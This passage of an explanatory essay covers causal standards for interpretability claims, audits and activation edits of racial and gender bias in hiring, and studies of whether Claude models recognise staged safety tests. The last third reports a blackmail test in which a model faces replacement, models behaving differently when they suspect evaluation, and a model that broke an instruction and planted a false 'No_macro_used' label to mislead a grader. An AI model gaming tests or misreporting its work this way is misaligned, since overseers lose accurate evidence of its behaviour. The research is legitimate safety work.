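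Further interventions do show which circuit is correct. Setting A to 1 makes the real network output 1 even when X is 0. The circuit with only B predicts 0, so it is wrong, and setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both nodes passes every test. Adding tests can narrow the set of explanations that fit perfectly but never widen it. In a large model, though, nobody knows in advance which tests would distinguish the candidates, and the paper recommends reporting all the remaining explanations instead of picking one.

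### Association, average effects and single answers

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about models by the evidence each claim needs, using a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its example is a model that refuses dangerous requests.

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it doesn't support |
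|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable at this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activation change how often the model refuses? | The edit has this average effect on the prompts tested | This is the only mechanism, or it works on new kinds of prompt |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, which change would have made the model refuse? | This edit would have changed this answer | The same edit would work on other prompts |

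Evidence from one level doesn't establish a claim at the next. For example, an average effect can hide opposite changes in individual answers, as with the applicants' scores earlier. If an edit raises the number of refusals from 40 to 60 in 100 prompts, it may have changed as few as 20 answers or as many as all 100.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers to see how well researchers keep to these limits. They found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, for instance when a paper reported a successful probe in words that suggest the model uses the information. This was a pilot study, and the result depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap between claims and evidence to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable experiments.

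They also consider most counterfactual claims unverifiable without controlled supervision. This may seem too pessimistic, because a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at once. If the researcher holds any random sampling fixed, the result is exactly what the edited network would have answered.

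It is hard to know what situation an edit represents. "The model would have complied if it hadn't taken the prompt for a test" describes a situation in which the model processes the same prompt but doesn't classify it as a test. To check the claim, a researcher has to decide what the edited activation would have been in that situation and which other activations would also have differed. Running the network can't answer either question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar distinction. The effect of a fully specified edit has one correct value, but this doesn't imply that the mechanism is located in the edited component.

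The choice of inputs also limits what the tools can show, as it did for the probe whose three kinds of reasoning each came from a different benchmark. Joshi and colleagues likewise suggest collecting data in which the properties vary separately.

### A five-part evaluation

Barez and colleagues propose evaluating every claim about a model's internals in five ways, because a method can do well on one evaluation and badly on another. Most of their measures use the effect of an edit, s(x), which is how much the model's performance on input x falls when the researcher replaces the activations of the components the claim is about.

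| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the method's importance scores match the effects of real edits? | Correlation between the scores and s(x) |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components explain? | Share of inputs on which s(x) is larger than a chosen minimum in either direction |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement across random seeds, settings and paraphrases |
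| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | Performance lost when the researcher replaces them, or kept when only they are intact |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | How much more accurately people predict the model's behaviour with it than without it |

Several of these measures depend on choices that a reader needs to see. For tools that rebuild activations, one measure of completeness is

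loss recovery = (L_rebuilt − L_ablated) / (L_original − L_ablated)

where L is the model's prediction loss. If the loss is 2.0 normally and 2.2 with the rebuilt activations, the result depends on how much damage the ablation does. When setting the activations to zero raises the loss to 10, recovery is 97.5%. When replacing them with their average raises it only to 4, recovery is 90%. The tool is no better in the first case.

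The measure of specificity has a similar weakness. It divides the average effect on the target behaviour by the sum of the average effects on all the behaviours tested, ignoring signs:

specificity = |s(target)| / Σ |s(behaviour)|

If the effect is 0.5 on the target and 0.05 on each control behaviour, specificity is 0.83 with two controls and 0.5 with ten, so specificity scores are not comparable between studies with different numbers of controls. The formula also averages effects before taking absolute values, so opposite effects on a control behaviour can cancel out.

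The procedure has five steps. Researchers first state which model, layers and behaviour they are studying and what would count as success. They then choose baselines, apply the method with several seeds and settings, measure all five dimensions, and report everything, including failures and behaviour that remains unexplained. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, so a full report will usually include some weak results.

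They acknowledge that the thresholds for success have little theoretical basis, that studies with human participants are slow and expensive, and that measuring everything may be impractical for large models. They suggest random directions, principal components, individual neurons and supervised probes as baselines, but omit a network with random weights, the control that revealed the problems with the sentiment probe and the labels for untrained Pythia models.

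## The full chain tested on hiring decisions and safety evaluations

A model may favour some job applicants because of their race or sex, and it may behave well in a safety test because it recognises the test. Showing either requires evidence for all three links. In hiring, researchers can change the concept by changing a name, and the decision is a yes or no. Every link is harder to check in safety testing, because the concept is the model's suspicion that it is being tested, which it may never put into words.

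### Changing the name on a CV

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, took 111 real CVs from information technology and asked language models whether to interview each candidate. They varied the names and pronouns on each CV to signal whether the candidate was Black or White and a man or a woman. They tested four open models (Gemma 2 27B, two sizes of Gemma 3, and Mistral Small 24B) and several commercial ones, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination, and the main results are averages over the four.

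With a minimal prompt, the open models chose Black and White candidates for interviews at nearly the same rate. When the prompt also included the name, office locations and culture page of a real company, Meta, Mistral's gap grew from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates, and GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had gaps of 6 to 9 points. The models also favoured women over men, usually by less. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's page left the commercial models with gaps of a similar size.

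The racial gap disappeared when the commercial models had to give reasons before answering, but it returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Whether a model passes a fairness test can therefore depend on the prompt.

Names can suggest more than race, so Karvonen and Marks also tested anonymised CVs to which they added membership of a college's alumni group. The open models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory, which have mostly White students. The colleges also differ in other ways, such as prestige, but race is the most obvious thing that both the names and the colleges signal.

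Later audits mostly found the same direction of bias. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on CVs from the same dataset. Five favoured women and five favoured candidates with Black-sounding names, by about 3 to 5 points. These gaps were smaller than in the original study, and the researchers think this is because their models always reasoned before answering. Some of their automatic edits were imperfect, such as changing "Neil" to "Neila", replacing a common name with a rare one.

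*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) had 29 models choose between pairs of candidates for 177 occupations, with each candidate's sex, race and disability status stated outright. Models trained to follow instructions chose women 13% more often than equally qualified men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In ten comparisons of a model before and after this training, most of each effect appeared only after it.

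*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) audited 14 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on 24,024 pairs of applications per model. It found that the direction of bias had reversed across model generations.

### Removing the directions for race and sex

These audits establish that changing the name or label changes the decision, but not what happens in between. Karvonen and Marks looked for directions for race and sex using a separate set of short, artificial decision scenarios. They took the difference in means between the groups, divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, and rescaled the result to a vector u of length 1. They then edited the activation v at every layer and token:

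v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

This sets every activation's projection on u to b, the midpoint between the two groups' average projections. In early trials, setting the projection to zero instead left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

The edit usually reduced the gap in interview rates to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5. Because the edit gives every CV the same value along u, differences along u can't cause any gap that remains. A fall from 11 points to 1 therefore suggests that about 10 points depended on the edited directions. The reasoning is the same as in the earlier example of holding a feature at its old value.

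An edit could also close the gap by making a model accept almost everyone or almost no one. The overall interview rates rule this out, but they raise a different problem.

| Model | Interview rate before the edit | Interview rate after | Change on a general-knowledge test, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 39.7% | 32.9% | −0.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 79.6% | 79.3% | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.1% | 86.7% | −1.1 |
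| Gemma 3 12B | 53.5% | 67.0% | −3.7 |

Bias correction can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise in Gemma 3 12B's interview rate, although Karvonen and Marks consider it the main cause of the changes in interview rates. If two groups are the same size, raising one to the other's rate increases the overall rate by half the gap between them. Even if race and sex each produced a 12-point gap, the largest in the paper's averaged results, closing both this way would add only 12 points. The edit must also have changed something else about how this model judged candidates.

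The edit also began at the first layer and included the name itself, so it may have worked partly by making the names harder to tell apart. The college experiment suggests this isn't the full explanation, because removing the directions also reduced the gap between candidates from different colleges, even though Karvonen and Marks had found the directions using names. The directions evidently captured something that names and colleges share. Editing one layer at a time would help show which layers use it, and editing random directions at every layer would show how much any edit of this kind reduces the gap.

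### How far a race direction transfers

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find directions that represent race in Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They gave the models invented profiles of university and job applicants whose names suggested their race. Gemma admitted 26% more White than Black applicants, and Llama hired 60% more Asian than White applicants.

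When the researchers swapped values along these directions between applicants, the model's decision matched its decision when the name was changed in 74% to 85% of cases. The decision is only yes or no, so some matches would happen by chance. The search also worked best in Gemma with 500 directions, about a quarter of the 2,048 coordinates in each activation, so the directions could carry a lot of information besides race.

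Giving all applicants the same average values along these directions reduced Gemma's bias by 37% to 57%. Directions learned on university admissions also reduced bias in hiring. But they could fail after a change to the layout of the admissions prompt, or when the prompt stated the applicant's race instead of implying it through a name. The second failure suggests that a direction labeled "race" probably represents something narrower than race in general.

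Karvonen and Marks's edits transferred much better, from artificial scenarios to real CVs. Their models were larger, and they edited every layer and token, so the studies don't show which difference mattered. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) also found that the size and pattern of demographic bias varied substantially between model families and prompt formats. A company relying on such an edit would have to test it on the model and prompt it uses.

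### A direction for competence

A model could also discriminate indirectly, by representing some applicants as less competent. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for this in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B. They subtracted a model's mean activation on sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" from its mean activation on sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years". They used the projection of an activation onto the resulting direction as an expertise score.

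Steering along this direction changed hiring decisions. In Gemma 2 2B, steering one way raised the hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and steering the other way lowered it to 24.8%. The expertise score also varied between demographic groups, although one of the paper's captions describes the differences by gender and race as not significant. However, the models' hiring rates did not differ significantly between the groups.

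So a group can affect the score, and the score can affect the decision, without the group measurably affecting the decision. The group's effect may be too small to measure. Suppose that steering by 10 units raises the hiring rate by 25 percentage points, and that changing the name moves the score by 0.1 units. If the effect is proportional, changing the name changes the hiring rate by only 0.25 points, far too little to detect with 111 CVs. Alternatively, the name may have an opposite effect through another feature. Changing the name while holding the expertise score fixed would help distinguish these explanations.

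Fuentes and Mueller interpret the difference in scores as a hidden bias that could emerge in other circumstances. This is plausible because Karvonen and Marks found large gaps in models that had appeared fair until the prompt described a company. But the score doesn't always predict hiring decisions. In Llama 3 8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones.

Wang and colleagues also measured activations, but their measurement nearly repeats the behavioural result. They changed one candidate's label, such as "disabled", and projected the resulting change in the last token's activation onto the difference between the unembedding vectors for "1" and "2", the two possible answers. At the final layer, this is almost the same calculation that produces the model's answer. The projection measures how far the label moves the activation towards one answer, but it doesn't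 identify a feature for disability or test the effect of removing one.

### Whether the models' reasoning mentions race or sex

A model's written reasoning can fail to reveal that an applicant's race or sex affected its decision, which is a reason to look inside the model. Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning of several commercial models for mentions of race or sex and found none, even in conditions with a clear gap between groups. They also examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when the name and pronouns did, and again found none. In one case, Claude accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker" with the same CV. It noted the CV's unpolished format and the applicant's government background both times, but treated them as decisive only for Baker.

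Arcuschin and colleagues found more mixed results. GPT-4.1 mentioned one race-related concept in 6% of its initial responses, while Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5%. Grok sometimes explicitly inferred a candidate's likely race from the name. Claude Sonnet 4 cited race fairly often in one version of the test, but not in another that relied on names.

The two studies also counted differently. Arcuschin and colleagues called a bias "unverbalised" even if the model cited the concept in up to 30% of the responses where the decision had changed. The automatic judge they used to detect mentions agreed with human annotators on 84% of a sample and tended to report too many. To test their method on known biases, they told a model to favour certain applicants either secretly or openly. The method detected 85% of the secret biases and excluded all of the open ones.

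A model mentioning race wouldn't show that race caused its decision. Grok, for example, sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. Testing whether the model acted on race requires changing the applicant's name or the model's feature for race.

### Recognising a staged scenario

Researchers who test a model for dangerous behaviour often place it in an invented situation. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model reads that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. The test measures whether the model will blackmail him. If the model refuses only because it has recognised the test, the result is a poor guide to how it would behave outside tests.

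In the safety evaluation, the input is a staged scenario, the representation would be "this is a test", and the decision is whether to blackmail Kyle. The link from the input to the representation is less straightforward than in hiring, because the text may contain few signs that the scenario is staged. Researchers know it is staged, but the model can only respond to signs in the text, such as an implausibly convenient secret.

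Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this in Claude Opus 4.6 with a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. In one run, Opus refused to blackmail Kyle and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but a description of its activations included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Nobody can observe the model's actual belief, so the researchers tested this indirectly. They changed the conditions in three ways that should make the belief stronger or weaker, and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly. For each transcript, they sampled 50 tokens from the model's responses. They counted the transcript as showing awareness if an automatic grader found a reference to testing in any of the 50 descriptions. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions they had graded by hand.

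The measure is very sensitive to rare errors because a transcript counts as aware if any one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) would count as aware. A score of 20% for an evaluation therefore doesn't mean the model thinks there is a 20% chance of a test, as the researchers also point out.

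### Comparing tests with real use

The first comparison was between 16 sets of evaluations and transcripts of real use. The measure flagged two of 50 transcripts (4%) of Anthropic employees using Claude for coding. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the descriptions may have referred to that topic, a correlate of suspicion, rather than to suspicion itself.

Measured awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its output. The 4% baseline for ordinary coding is uncertain because it comes from only two flags in 50 transcripts. The true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation only slightly above 5% isn't clearly different from ordinary coding. Measured awareness was also low, although not zero, on a harder comparison set of real messages that Anthropic's systems had flagged as harmful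 or as attempts to get around safeguards.

The blackmail test was an exception because the autoencoder detected awareness less often than Opus stated it. It was also the only evaluation on which Opus mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts. Sampling only 50 tokens from a response of several thousand explains part of the gap, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to Opus's statement did not mention a test. A low autoencoder score is therefore weak evidence that the model did not suspect a test.

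On some evaluations, the descriptions named the benchmark, as in "Consistent with swebench task format". The model may have represented the format without concluding that it was being evaluated, just as a student can recognise an old exam question in a textbook without thinking they are taking an exam. The verbaliser, the part of the autoencoder that writes the descriptions, could also have added the benchmark's name even if the model did not represent it.

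### Steering the suspicion and rewriting the prompts

For the second test, the researchers compared activations on a prompt that told the model it was being tested with activations on a matched prompt that didn't. They added or subtracted the difference at every layer, scaled to a tenth of the typical length of a middle-layer activation. Adding it raised measured awareness and subtracting it lowered it on all six evaluations, including two multiple-choice benchmarks on which the model never mentioned a test.

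They also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which the difference was subtracted at several strengths on nine safety evaluations. Six had almost no measured awareness before any subtraction. On the other three, subtracting more strongly reduced both the awareness in the descriptions and the awareness the model stated.

This result is partly automatic because the steering changed the same activations that the verbaliser then described. A good verbaliser should therefore mention testing even if the model has drawn no conclusion. The fall in the model's own statements is more informative, because those come from the model's output rather than the autoencoder.

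In the third test, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real use. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness was the same or lower on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The rewritten prompts were still tests, so the fall shows that the measure responds to how obvious a test is. But the rewriting also removed the lettered options and exam-like wording, so the measure could have fallen because the verbaliser no longer detected the format. It would be useful to add exam-style questions from real students, which have the format of a test but don't evaluate the model.

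The three manipulations have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes an accidental explanation less likely. They support the second link, that Opus represents something close to "this is a test" without always saying so. They don't show that this representation changes what Opus decides to do, because the outcome measured in all three was awareness, not behaviour.

The same limitation applies to a case that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount from the system card Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros in a program, but it used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The descriptions presented this as a trick to mislead a grader. The program shows that the model broke the instruction and left a false label, but only the descriptions connect the label to a grader. Researchers could test that connection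 by suppressing the representation behind those descriptions and checking whether the false label disappears.

### Removing "fake" and "fictional"

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* comes closer to testing the third link. It used the Jacobian lens, which lists words that an activation disposes a model to say. In safety evaluations, the lens showed words about strategy, such as "leverage", and sometimes words such as "fake" and "fictional". Ablating the representations behind "fake" and "fictional" could make the model behave maliciously when it otherwise had not.

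Two other findings in the same paper show why the change in behaviour isn't enough to establish the natural interpretation, that the model behaved better because it recognised the scenario as a test.

The word "fictional" also appears in the lens when a model plays a character other than Claude. A model can represent a scenario as a story without representing it as a test. Removing "fictional" might therefore change how the model interprets the scenario, for example by making it treat the threat from Kyle as real, even if it had never represented the scenario as a test.

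Removing the representations of other words that appear in the lens can also make behaviour worse. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even without interruptions, and words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Ablating the representations of these words largely reversed the improvement. If the vector for "fictional" overlaps with vectors for caution or honesty, removing it could directly weaken the model's restraint.

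Ablating random directions of the same size would show whether any equally large edit causes harmful behaviour. It wouldn't show whether the edit to "fictional" removed some of the model's caution, because a random direction is unlikely to contain much caution. A better check would be to ablate the same representations while the model handles dangerous requests from real users. If the model then complied more often, the edit would have weakened its caution in general.

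Researchers could also add "fictional" to a realistic scenario. This should improve the model's behaviour if it behaves well because it suspects a test, and worsen it if it treats fiction as permission to do harmful things. They could also subtract the steering direction built from prompts about testing. If this had the same effect as removing "fictional", the result would be harder to attribute to the word's other meanings.

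The most direct test would adapt the one described earlier for a man's and a woman's CV. The researcher would run a more realistic version of the scenario, hold the representation of "this is a test" at its value from an obviously staged version, and measure how much of any rise in blackmail over the staged version disappears. Both versions would need the same incentive for blackmail and the same likely consequences, because a more realistic story might also make blackmail look more likely to work.

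The experiment in which Opus 4.6 gave even numbers for a reward has some of these parts. The descriptions also mentioned a suspicion that this might be an alignment evaluation. The researchers edited only the reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether the suspicion affected the answer. Every answer after the edit was still a number, which is evidence that the edit didn't disrupt the model generally.

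All of this evidence on test awareness comes from Anthropic researchers studying the company's own models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code, along with trained autoencoders for several open models, so other researchers can repeat the three manipulations on those models while measuring behaviour.
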